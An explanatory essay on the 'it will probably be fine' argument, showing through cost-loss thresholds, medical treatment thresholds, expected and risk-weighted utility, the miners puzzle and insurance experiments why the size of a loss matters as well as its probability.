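# Does "It Will Probably Be Fine" Justify Ignoring Less Likely Disasters?

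## What does the "most likely fine" argument claim?

The "most likely fine" argument is that we may set a bad outcome aside because a good one is more likely than not. People apply it to medical tests, investments, storms, epidemics and wars, usually by saying something like "it will probably be fine". Whether the inference is sound is a question for epistemology, the study of what people have good reason to believe, and decision theory, the study of how they should choose when they do not know what will happen.

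In one round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, a player has a five in six chance of surviving, or about 83 percent. The player is "most likely fine," but almost nobody thinks that this settles whether to play. Tom Chivers (2020), in UnHerd, used the example against commentators who had played down the coronavirus early that year. He argued that someone who is 90 percent sure that no pandemic is coming also believes that there is a 10 percent chance of one.

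Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The good outcome is more likely than not.
2. So assume that it will happen.
3. So choose, and feel, as one would if it were certain.

In roulette the first step is true and the trouble starts straight after it.

Even the first step needs some care, because "most likely" and "more likely than not" are different claims. If someone rolls a 120-sided die until it shows a one, the chance of stopping at the first roll is 1/120. The chance of stopping at the second is 119/120 × 1/120, which is slightly smaller, and the chance keeps falling with each later roll. The game is therefore most likely to last one roll, but *Most likely is not likely* points out that the probability of this is below 1 percent. Showing only that a good outcome is the most likely of many does not establish step 1.

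Boaz Barak's recent essay *You will be OK* comes close to stating the whole argument. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI alignment at OpenAI, wrote it for young readers who are frightened of AI. In an addendum from January 2026, he says the title contains both a prediction and a working hypothesis. The prediction is that AI will most likely vastly improve most people's lives. The working hypothesis is that people should live day to day as though they will be OK, partly because he thinks that outcome is the most likely. (His other reason, about control, is a separate argument discussed below.) Barak still wants governments and companies, including OpenAI, to prepare for the worst.

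One reader objected that a probability above one half does not show how much thought the other outcomes deserve. People avoid smoking because of lung cancer, though the reader supposed that most smokers do not die of it, and they wear seatbelts on journeys that will almost certainly end well. Another reader objected that "you will be OK" is a claim of fact, while "don't spend too much time worrying" is a plan, and an argument for the plan is not evidence for the fact. The reverse is what matters here, since evidence that things will probably go well does not by itself settle what to do.

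### Credence and expected loss

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Probability" is a broader term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses it for both credences, which it calls subjective probabilities, and objective chances, such as the chance that a fair die lands on six. In Russian roulette the two match, since anyone who knows how the revolver works will have a credence of 5/6 in surviving. There is no such mechanism on which to base a credence that a war will not break out.

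Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a traveller faces two possible mishaps. One has a probability of 0.4 and would cost £50, and the other has a probability of 0.1 and would cost £1,000. The expected losses are 0.4 × £50 = £20 and 0.1 × £1,000 = £100. Each mishap probably won't happen, and the expensive one is the less likely of the two, but its expected loss is five times as large.

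The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation, which is probability times severity. A risk can be low in the first sense and very high in the second, so "the risk is low" can lead people to overlook severity. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, uses "risk" only for likelihood and effect together in *ALARP "at a glance"* (the letters stand for "as low as reasonably practicable"), explaining that "you have to have both parts to make sense of it". Chivers writes that a 10 percent chance of ten deaths is as worrying as one certain death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but that doesn't settle whether people ought to worry equally about them, and some philosophers think the technical definitions leave out things that matter.

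Step 2 of the argument changes the traveller's probability of a mishap from 0.1 to 0, which reduces the expected loss from £100 to zero. Whether the traveller should pay for a precaution also depends on its cost, but the traveller can't properly compare the two if the expected loss is treated as zero. Step 2 also removes the admission that the traveller might be wrong. *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* observes that stating a belief as a probability conveys this admission.

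People do round in this way, even with the numbers in front of them. Johnson, Merchant and Keil's *Belief digitization* reports eight studies in which participants treated uncertain information as simply true or simply false when reasoning further from it. Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, tested this with share prices. They told participants that a foreign government had a 70 percent chance of raising public spending and a 30 percent chance of cutting it, and asked them to forecast an American share index three months ahead. When the text implied that higher spending would probably lift the market, the average forecast was a rise of 3.57 percent. When neither policy was likely to lift the market, it was 0.33 percent. When only the less likely policy, the cut, was likely to lift the market, participants who gave that 30 percent its proper weight should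 have forecast a rise of about 1.75 percent. The average was 0.37 percent, practically the same as if a cut were impossible.

Participants may not have made an error here, because someone asked for a future price may reasonably give the single most likely price instead of an average over the possibilities. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly every participant would have had to read the question that way to produce such numbers. Their first experiment is less open to this objection, because it asked for the probability that the market would rise, and the laws of probability require counting the less likely branch. Participants ignored that branch anyway. When asked directly, the same people gave the more likely policy a probability of a little over 80 percent, so they accepted that they might be wrong but forecast as if they could not be. These forecasts are good evidence that people take step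 2, but weaker evidence of what they would do with their own money.

The rounding affects hopes as well as fears. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Scott Alexander (2020) describes surveying a forum on probabilistic reasoning about cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in case a future civilisation can revive them. Frequent users of the forum, many of whom had already paid for cryonics, gave it a 12 percent chance of success, while a control group with no interest in it said 15 percent. Alexander suggests that the control group went from "less than 50 percent" to "it won't work" to "don't sign up", while the frequent users thought a 12 percent chance of eternal life was worth the price. The survey was informal, he inferred the groups' reasoning, and he allows that both figures may be much too high. Still, the frequent users gave the lower estimate, so a more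 optimistic forecast does not explain their greater interest in cryonics.

Sometimes step 2 is harmless and only step 3 goes wrong. A driver can assume a safe arrival when booking a table for dinner, because a missed reservation matters little. That assumption does not justify driving to the restaurant without a seatbelt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a higher-stakes example, an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. Delaying the flight for a sound engine is a nuisance, but taking off with a defective one may kill everybody on board, so a mechanic who thinks the engine is probably all right has not given the airline a reason to fly.

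### Three ways of ignoring a risk

"Set it aside" can mean taking no precaution, gathering no further information, or giving the matter no thought. People often do one of these without the others. Barak recommends wearing a seatbelt, staying off motorcycles and then putting traffic accidents out of one's mind, which is precaution without thought. People who lie awake over a medical result but don't call the doctor are thinking about a risk without acting on it.

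People forget that they should keep gathering information even after concluding that a product is probably safe. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers tested them in laboratory crashes, using dummies of many builds, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design accordingly. The tests gave them fair grounds for thinking the airbags were safe, but the airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor. Engineers studied real accidents to learn how these injuries happened, then made them much rarer and less severe. Many countries legally require this kind of monitoring for medicines after they go on sale.

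The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, likewise names further investigation and precautionary measures as separate responses that a credible risk of disaster calls for. Reading for an hour takes much less sacrifice than cancelling a flight, while dread can do a lot of harm and doesn't make anyone safer by itself. So "it will probably be fine" might be a decent reason to stop fretting but a poor reason to skip the reading. A speaker who doesn't specify which conclusion they mean can slide from the modest one to the reckless one.

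### Arguments that sound the same

A person who dismisses a danger may not be using the "most likely fine" argument, but may instead think that the risk is negligible. That is a much stronger claim than step 1, since a disaster with a probability of 0.45 also leaves the good outcome more likely than not. Chappell complains that when other philosophers dismiss the risk from AI, he usually cannot tell whether they are confident that the risk is negligible or think that we should ignore it even though it is not. The two positions need different replies, because evidence can refute the first, but someone who holds the second may already accept all the evidence. How small a risk must be to count as negligible is a separate question. The reader who raised smoking and seatbelts against *You will be OK* put the bar for "not worth thinking about" at well under 1 percent.

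Or they may think that nothing can be done, which is Barak's other reason. He writes that if there is a probability X of a doom beyond your control, it is best to concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. He adds that this makes sense for individuals as long as X is bounded away from 1. That condition allows X = 0.8, where disaster would be the more likely outcome and the advice would be the same. This argument therefore depends on the disaster being beyond your control, rather than on things probably being fine.

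That premise can be wrong. Barak's example is the Cold War, when Americans and Russians went about their lives under a real threat of nuclear war. A reader replied that fairly simple precautions would have made survival much more likely, and that societies neglected them partly because people thought either the war would not happen or everyone would die. Another reader doubted this, expecting supply chains to collapse. Barak granted that the United States perhaps should have built the fallout shelters whose funding it cut in the 1970s, but maintained that people were still wise not to live in fear. His reply in effect separated two claims that had looked like one, about whether to prepare for a disaster and about how much to think about it.

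Another argument is "nobody knows, so it will be fine". It lacks step 1, because someone who has no idea of the probability can't say that the good outcome is more likely than not. Alexander objects to the attitude of "who knows anything, whatever" because people can be unsure what will happen and still be quite sure what to do about it.

### Why sensible people use it

The argument gives the right answer in most everyday cases. For example, if a café is probably open, walking there and finding it shut wastes ten minutes, while staying at home when it was open means missing about ten pleasant minutes. When the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, acting on the likelier outcome is the best choice, and an expected-loss calculation would give the same answer but take longer.

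Calculation also takes time. *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell spends hundreds of hours a year on cost-effectiveness estimates, which is reasonable because they determine where tens of millions of dollars go. Someone choosing headphones should probably not spend an afternoon modelling the decision.

Johnson and Hill defend the habit on similar grounds, though their experiments show it at its worst. Much ordinary reasoning takes many steps, each depending on the one before, and people may be unable to follow every possibility to the end. If they can follow only one, they do best to follow the most likely. There is also a case for staying calm. Barak, whose job includes making an AI catastrophe less probable, thinks that worrying about it all the time would be bad for his health and for the work.

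Experience then seems to confirm the habit, because someone who ignores one-in-ten dangers will be right nine times out of ten and will remember being right. But none of the three steps includes the size of the loss. This does no harm with cafés, trains and parcels, where the loss is always small, so a person can make the inference thousands of times without having a reason to notice the omission.

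## At what probability does a precaution pay?

Weather forecasters have long had a rule that does include the size of the loss, called the cost-loss model. It goes back at least to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish scientist Anders Ångström. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains how it applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grit a road tonight, when the forecast gives only a probability.

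Suppose that ice on the road would cause a loss L, and that gritting costs C and prevents all of it. The expense then depends on what the road crew does and on what the weather does:

| | Ice forms | No ice forms |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the road | C | C |
| Stay at home | L | 0 |

Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If the crew stays at home and the road ices over, the loss is L, so when the probability of ice is p, the expected loss from staying at home is pL. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, that is, when p is greater than C/L. The ratio C/L is the crew's action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. If gritting costs a tenth of what an icy road would cost, the crew should go out whenever the chance of ice is above 10 percent.

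Few precautions work completely. If one prevents only a share e of the loss, someone who takes it pays C and still has an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. The difference between pL and p(1 − e)L is peL, which is what the precaution saves on average, so it pays when peL is greater than C:

p > C/(eL)

Richardson gets the same result from a more general table, which allows a different cost for each combination of acting or not acting and disaster or no disaster. The threshold probability is always the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

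Suppose a householder would lose £100,000 in a flood and could buy barriers for £5,000 that would prevent 80 percent of the damage. The barriers save more than they cost on average if the chance of a flood during their life is above 5,000/(0.8 × 100,000), or 6.25 percent. If the chance is 15 percent, they save 0.15 × £80,000 = £12,000 on average, which is £7,000 more than they cost. If the chance is 1 percent, they save only £800 on average, so the householder shouldn't buy them. The house will probably stay dry in both cases, so the householder can't use that fact alone to decide whether to buy the barriers.

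### When one half is the right threshold

For a fully effective precaution, the threshold C/L is one half only when the two possible mistakes cost the same. A crew that grits a road needlessly wastes C. If the crew stays at home on an icy night, it loses L when it could have spent C, so the mistake costs L − C. These amounts are equal when C is half of L. The two mistakes are about equally bad for the trip to the café that may be shut, so "more likely than not" is the correct test there.

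The threshold can also be above one half, so the cost-loss rule does not inherently favour caution. If complete protection against a £100,000 loss costs £60,000, it is worth buying only when the probability of the loss is above 60 percent. At 55 percent the householder should not buy it, even though the loss will probably happen.

In practice, though, the threshold often seems to be far below one half. Richardson collects cost-loss ratios from several studies: 0.03 for raisin growers drying fruit, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines choosing fuel loads, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A ratio of 0.125 means that leaving an icy road ungritted costs eight times as much as gritting it. If the chance of ice is 40 percent, the road will probably be fine, but the expected loss from not gritting it is still 3.2 times the cost of gritting. There are only a few such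 studies, and Richardson admits that little is known about what most users of forecasts stand to lose. He thinks general economic considerations also make low ratios more likely than high ones.

He also shows what people can lose by acting on a forecast without a probability. He used five-day-ahead forecasts of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day, covering the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A plain "rain" or "no rain" forecast could give users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40 percent of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 would have done as well without it, by always taking the precaution or never taking it. Everyone did better when they had the probability and applied their own threshold.

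Part of this improvement comes from better information, because the plain forecast was based on a single run of the weather model and the probabilities were based on many. But Richardson also applied fixed thresholds of 20, 50 and 80 percent to those same probabilities, and no single threshold suited everyone. A forecaster who reports only the more likely outcome in effect sets a 50 percent threshold for other people without knowing their costs.

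The rule depends on accurate probabilities. When forecasts give a 20 percent chance of rain, it should rain about 20 percent of the time. Weather services can check this against thousands of past forecasts and correct for errors. Someone estimating the chance of a war has much less to check against.

### The treatment threshold

A doctor whose patient may have a disease has a similar decision to make, because a treatment that helps people who have the disease may harm people who don't. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the usual formula to a 1975 paper by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Rearranging gives the treatment threshold:

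p > 1/(1 + B/H)

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is one half. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 percent, so the doctor should treat even patients who are probably healthy, as long as their chance of disease is above 10 percent. This rule is equivalent to the cost-loss rule. A needless precaution does harm of C, and a needed one brings a net benefit of eL − C. Substituting these for H and B gives the same threshold as before, C/(eL).

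Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between, letting the result decide. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. A safe, accurate test for a serious, treatable disease can be worth ordering even if the patient is probably well.

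Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the idea to patients who have already taken medicine for 6 to 12 months after a blood clot in a vein. Continuing with an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, makes another clot less likely but bleeding more likely. In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 42 of 594 patients on a placebo had another clot (7.1 percent), compared with 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3 percent), so the drug prevented about 81 percent of clots. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8 percent. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is a 5.9 percent chance of another clot (0.048/0.812).

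Without the drug, a patient with the average risk in that trial has almost a 93 percent chance of avoiding another clot, but by this calculation should still take it. The margin is narrow because the drug lowers the risk of a clot by 5.8 percentage points and raises the risk of bleeding by 4.8.

The threshold also depends on how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3 percent. Two patients with the same 3 percent risk could therefore reasonably make opposite choices, and a doctor who says only that another clot is unlikely hasn't told them enough to choose.

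### Risks that recur

The £5,000 barriers were a waste of money at a 1 percent chance of flooding. But that was the chance over the whole life of the barriers, and people often quote risks per year. If the chance of a flood is 1 percent each year, and one year's weather does not affect the next, the chance of 30 years without a flood is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 percent, which leaves about a 26 percent chance of at least one flood.

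If the risk of a flood stays at 1 percent a year, "It will probably be fine this year" is true every year. After 69 years, however, the householder is more likely than not to have had a flood. The risk accumulates much faster in Russian roulette, where someone who spins the cylinder before each round has only a 48 percent chance of surviving four rounds.

Whether this makes a precaution worthwhile depends on whether its cost also recurs. Suppose the barriers cost £5,000 once and last for 30 years. The expected number of floods in that time is 0.3, so the barriers save an average of 0.3 × £80,000 = £24,000 and are well worth buying. This ignores interest and assumes that the owner repairs the house after each flood. Hiring the barriers for £5,000 a year would cost £150,000 over the same period and save the same £24,000. A small yearly risk can therefore justify a single large expense, such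 as moving to higher ground or building a sea wall, when it would not justify a similar expense every year.

The calculation also assumes that each year brings a new chance of disaster. A 1 percent chance that a house contains asbestos does not become 26 percent after 30 years, because the house either contains it or doesn't. Many risks are a mixture of the two kinds. Someone who lives beside a river for 30 years without a flood has faced a recurring danger, but has also gained some evidence that the yearly risk is lower than they feared.

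### The miners

Someone who reasons that things will most likely be fine will at least consider the right option when there are only two, even if they then reject it, but may overlook it when there are three. The standard example comes from Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), who take it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credited an earlier version to Donald Regan. Ten miners are in danger from rising floodwater. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but that would send all the water into the other. If they leave both open, each shaft floods halfway and only the miner who is lowest down drowns.

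| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten drown |
| Block shaft B | All ten drown | All ten live |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live |

In the usual version, as Shaffer tells it, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. Suppose instead that they are in A with probability 0.6. Blocking A then saves 0.6 × 10 = 6 miners on average, blocking B saves 4, and blocking neither saves 9 for certain. If the probability that they are in A is p, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, so it saves more than blocking neither only when p is above 0.9.

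Rescuers who assume that the miners are in A, because they probably are, will block A and run a 40 percent risk of drowning everyone. If they assume the miners are in B, they will block B. Rescuers who decide what is true and then choose the best action for that situation will never leave both shafts open, because doing so is second best wherever the miners are. They also won't leave both open if they look for the option that will probably turn out fine, because blocking A gives a better than even chance that nobody dies, while blocking neither makes it certain that somebody will.

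Farmers make a less deadly choice of this kind when they plant half a field with a crop that does well in wet years and half with one that does well in dry years. After the harvest they can always say which crop they should have planted everywhere, but they couldn't have known that in the spring, and planting both may still have been the best decision.

Kolodny and MacFarlane think it obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft, and expect most moral theories to agree. But they are puzzled by an argument that seems to show otherwise. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A; if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B; and the miners are in one or the other. It seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this conclusion by denying that modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", is always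 valid.

Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks the example does not require anything so drastic. He denies that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A. It would be best if all ten lived, but he holds that blocking A without knowing where the miners are exposes them to an irresponsible risk, and is wrong even if they happen to be in A and all survive. If he is right, someone who ignored a serious danger and came to no harm has not shown that ignoring it was sensible.

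People who disagree about whether to tie "ought" so closely to what the rescuers know would still have them leave the shafts open until they learn where the miners are. Their dispute is about the meaning of "ought". Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who has learned that the miners are in A and tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers, which is hard to explain if the rescuers meant only that leaving the shafts open was the best choice given their own evidence.

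Kolodny and MacFarlane also reject a suggestion by G. E. Moore that resembles the "most likely fine" argument. Moore thought that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those they don't know, but that they may be justified in saying they ought to do whatever is probably best. Suppose a driver is approaching a blind intersection. There is very probably no car coming, and if there is none, it is best to speed through. By Moore's reasoning, the driver would be justified in saying "I ought to speed through", which is plainly wrong.

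The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, explains why. The driver needs to know how much better some outcomes are than others, not just which are better. They illustrate this by replacing the possible collision with a mud puddle. The probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes stay the same, but the driver may now have no reason to slow down.

### Why large losses weigh more

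The cost-loss rule as stated so far treats a loss of £100,000 as exactly twenty times as bad as a loss of £5,000. For most households it is worse, because losing £5,000 might mean giving up a holiday, while losing £100,000 might mean losing their home. Economists and philosophers therefore replace money with utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person concerned. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) calls expected utility theory the best-known theory of decisions under uncertainty. The theory recommends the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

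A common assumption is that utility rises with the logarithm of a person's wealth. This makes a fall from £100,000 to £10,000 as bad as a fall from £10,000 to £1,000, since each divides the person's wealth by ten. Suppose someone with £100,000 faces a 1 percent chance of losing £90,000. With logarithms to base ten, the utility of £100,000 is 5 and the utility of £10,000 is 4, so the expected utility is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 4 = 4.99. Having about £97,724 for certain would give the same utility. This person should therefore be willing to pay up to about £2,276 to remove the risk, which is about two and a half times the expected loss of £900.

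By the plain money rule, a precaution costing £2,276 against a £90,000 loss pays only when the probability of the loss is above about 2.5 percent. With logarithmic utility, it is just worth buying at 1 percent for someone with £100,000. The threshold is lower because the loss is large relative to the person's wealth, which is also why it makes sense to insure a house but decline the extended warranty on a kettle. Someone with £1 million should pay at most about £943 to remove the same risk. If the person with £100,000 faces a 1 percent chance of losing only £900, they should pay at most a few pence more than the expected loss of £9.

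Insurance is possible because a company can take on many such risks at once. If 10,000 people each have a 1 percent chance of losing £90,000, and one person's loss does not make another's more likely, the company can expect about 100 claims costing £9 million. More than 130 claims would be very unusual. The company could charge each customer £1,500 and have £6 million left, on average, for expenses and profit. Each customer pays £600 more than their expected loss and has a 99 percent chance of getting nothing back, yet by the calculation above the policy is still worth buying. The scheme can fail if a single flood reaches all 10,000 houses, and it doesn't help with losses that money can't repair.

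People can also find their own action threshold without putting a price on anything. In a method Richardson describes, the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person chooses between paying for the precaution and risking the worst outcome, at various probabilities. Their threshold is the probability at which they have no preference. A householder whose threshold is 2 percent should buy protection whenever the risk is higher, even if the money rule gives a threshold of 5 percent. Such a person is risk-averse, as Richardson thinks most users of forecasts probably are.

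Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that the best false alarm rate for a warning system depends on whether the aim is to reduce expected losses or extreme ones. In his example, a hazard such as a hard frost has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring on each day of a 30-day month, and protecting against it costs a tenth of the damage it would do. To minimise the expected total loss, the system should issue false alarms on about 8 percent of the days without a frost. Someone who cares more about avoiding an exceptionally expensive month should accept false alarms on about 23 percent of those days. Stephenson also finds that as a hazard becomes rarer, warnings can reduce the expected loss only if they are much rarer than the hazard, partly because forecasts of extreme events tend to be poor. A system built to minimise expected loss will then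 miss most of the disasters, so someone who could not recover from one may reasonably want more warnings.

The logarithmic assumption cannot be right for every loss. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a person with this utility function would give up almost everything they own to avoid the slightest chance of losing all of it. More generally, as Smith points out, expected utility theory provides no way to ignore an outcome just because it is improbable, which some philosophers consider a flaw when the probabilities are tiny.

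The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a different account of caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In expected utility theory, people are cautious with money because each extra pound is worth less to them than the last. Buchak thinks people may also reasonably give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, even when every pound, or every life, counts the same. In her risk-weighted theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse one, plus the possible improvement multiplied by a function of the probability of getting it. In expected utility theory, that function is the probability itself. A cautious person might use its square, though Buchak does not require any particular function.

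Squaring turns a 99 percent chance of escaping a loss into 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, so the loss gets nearly twice its usual weight. Someone who values every pound equally would then pay up to £1,791 to remove a 1 percent chance of losing £90,000. They would also pay almost £18 to remove a 1 percent chance of losing £900, whereas a person with £100,000 and logarithmic utility would pay little more than £9. The miners' rescuers, counting every life equally, should block shaft A only if the probability that the miners are there is above about 95 percent, instead of 90. When a fully effective precaution costs half of the possible loss, someone who squares probabilities and values every pound equally should take it if the probability of the loss is above about 29 percent, instead of 50.

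Defenders of expected utility object that Buchak's theory breaks a principle they find compelling. The principle is that if two options would give the same result when a particular event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them. Buchak replies that it can, because it affects how well or badly the whole gamble could turn out, and a sensible person may care about securing a decent minimum.

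Paying more than the expected loss to remove a risk is also harder to justify when the choice is repeated. Someone who pays £18 to remove each of a thousand separate 1 percent risks of losing £900 will spend £18,000 to avoid about ten losses totalling about £9,000. They can avoid this by considering the thousand risks together, because the total loss is fairly predictable. But then the most they should pay for any one precaution depends on which other risks they consider with it.

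## How do people respond to risks below even odds?

Insurance is most useful against losses that people can't afford to bear. But *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) found in a series of laboratory studies that people bought more of it against small losses that were fairly likely. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) gives the figures from one experiment, in which participants managed a farm in an elaborate game. Among many other decisions, they chose whether to insure against each of five natural hazards. Every policy cost $500. Rarer hazards did proportionally more damage, so the expected loss from each was $495.

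| Probability of the hazard | Loss | Participants who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | $247,500 | 33 percent |
| 1 percent | $49,500 | 45 percent |
| 5 percent | $9,900 | 52 percent |
| 10 percent | $4,950 | 49 percent |
| 25 percent | $1,980 | 73 percent |

A player hit by the rarest hazard would have lost the whole farm, yet only a third of players insured against it. Anyone for whom a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad should have bought that policy first. But nearly three quarters of players insured against the one in four risk, so they weren't simply using the "most likely fine" argument. Each hazard would probably not strike, so that argument would have led them to decline all five policies.

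The 1977 paper discusses two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. Or each extra dollar of loss may hurt less than the one before, so that losing $247,500 feels less than 125 times as bad as losing $1,980. Slovic and colleagues suggested in 1978 that many people also treat insurance as an investment, and a policy against a likely loss is more likely to pay out. They had some sympathy for people who ignore risks below a threshold, because time and attention are limited, and someone who worried about every lift that might fall and every dam that might burst would get nothing done.

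Later experimenters have not always found the same pattern. Michael Theil, who studied how stating the probability differently affects the choice, reported contrasting results. Other economists ran a version in which participants could lose real money they had earned in a quiz. With the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up held constant, these participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. So a low probability alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people go uninsured.

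Outside the laboratory, many people go uninsured. In *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, Wagner (2021) found that fewer than 60 percent of American homeowners in high-risk flood zones bought flood insurance, although premiums were only two thirds of the cost of covering them. At that price, the policy is a good buy even for someone who is not averse to risk. Visible differences in how well houses were adapted to floods affected who bought insurance, but Wagner found no sign that homeowners acted on private knowledge of their risk.

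One possible reason is that homeowners don't know the odds and would have to make an effort to find out. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) showed that this effort could deter even people who maximise expected utility from buying insurance at a favourable price. Homeowners who suspect that the risk is tiny may not think it worth investigating, and so never learn that the policy is cheap. In a later web experiment, reported in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly told participants the probability of a hurricane and the loss it would cause, so they didn't have to find out for themselves. The choices of 63 percent were consistent with expected utility theory. This suggests that much of the neglect outside the experiment comes from not knowing the odds, though it doesn't prove that these participants calculated anything.

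### Nothing or far too much

An average can hide how differently people treat the same small risk. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1 percent. There, the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents.

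People may not think hard about 4 cents, so McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40 and repeated the 1 percent gamble for 50 rounds. The bids split in the same way and stayed split. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar division in an experiment with large sums at stake, where many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probabilities vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest offered more. Because the split appeared at both small and large stakes, it is a more robust finding than the pattern in the farm game.

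It also means that a group can ignore small risks and panic about them at the same time. But the bidders who offered nothing were different people from those who offered too much. To show that one person can make both mistakes, researchers have to change something about how that person encounters the risk.

### Learning the odds from experience

How people respond to a risk depends partly on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read descriptions of gambles with the probabilities stated. The other half could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one for a final draw that counted. Each student faced three of six problems.

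One problem closely resembled an insurance decision. Students could lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is an expected loss of 3.2. The certain loss was the choice of 64 percent of those who read the odds, but only 28 percent of those who learned them by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six. The stakes were small, at 2 cents a point.

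The students typically drew only about seven times from each button, so an event with a 10 percent chance on each draw had about a 48 percent chance (0.9^7) of never appearing. In small samples, a rare event is also more likely to turn up less often than expected than more often, and this happened to 78 percent of the students. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected went on to gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of their sampling predicted 75 percent of their final choices, while the first half predicted 59 percent.

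This may not be a mistake in reasoning, because a student who has pressed a button seven times without a loss cannot know there is a loss to fear. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains the difference between the groups, in which case people may weigh rare events well once they have seen them. Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The difference between how people respond to described and experienced odds is better established than any single explanation of it. The cause may not matter much to a householder, because seven dry years beside a river are poor evidence about a flood that comes once in a century.

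Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination to show how the difference could lead sensible people to disagree. Parents who looked up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough could read that up to 1 child in 1,000 would develop a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 would have a seizure. Their doctor knew the same figures but had vaccinated many children and seen almost no such reactions. The parents may give the risk of a seizure too much weight and the doctor too little, even though both accept the figures.

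The same person can also switch from one response to the other. When experimenters offered people a choice between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tended at first to take the certain loss. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they preferred to gamble. The odds had not changed, but the description had drawn their attention to the larger loss, and they thought about it less after a few uneventful rounds. Homeowners may do something similar when they buy flood insurance after a flood and let it lapse a few dry years later.

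### Fear and the odds

Some bad outcomes are so upsetting that their probability has little effect on how people respond. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid the risk of losing $20 in an imagined experiment. The typical answer was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. For the same chances of a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10.

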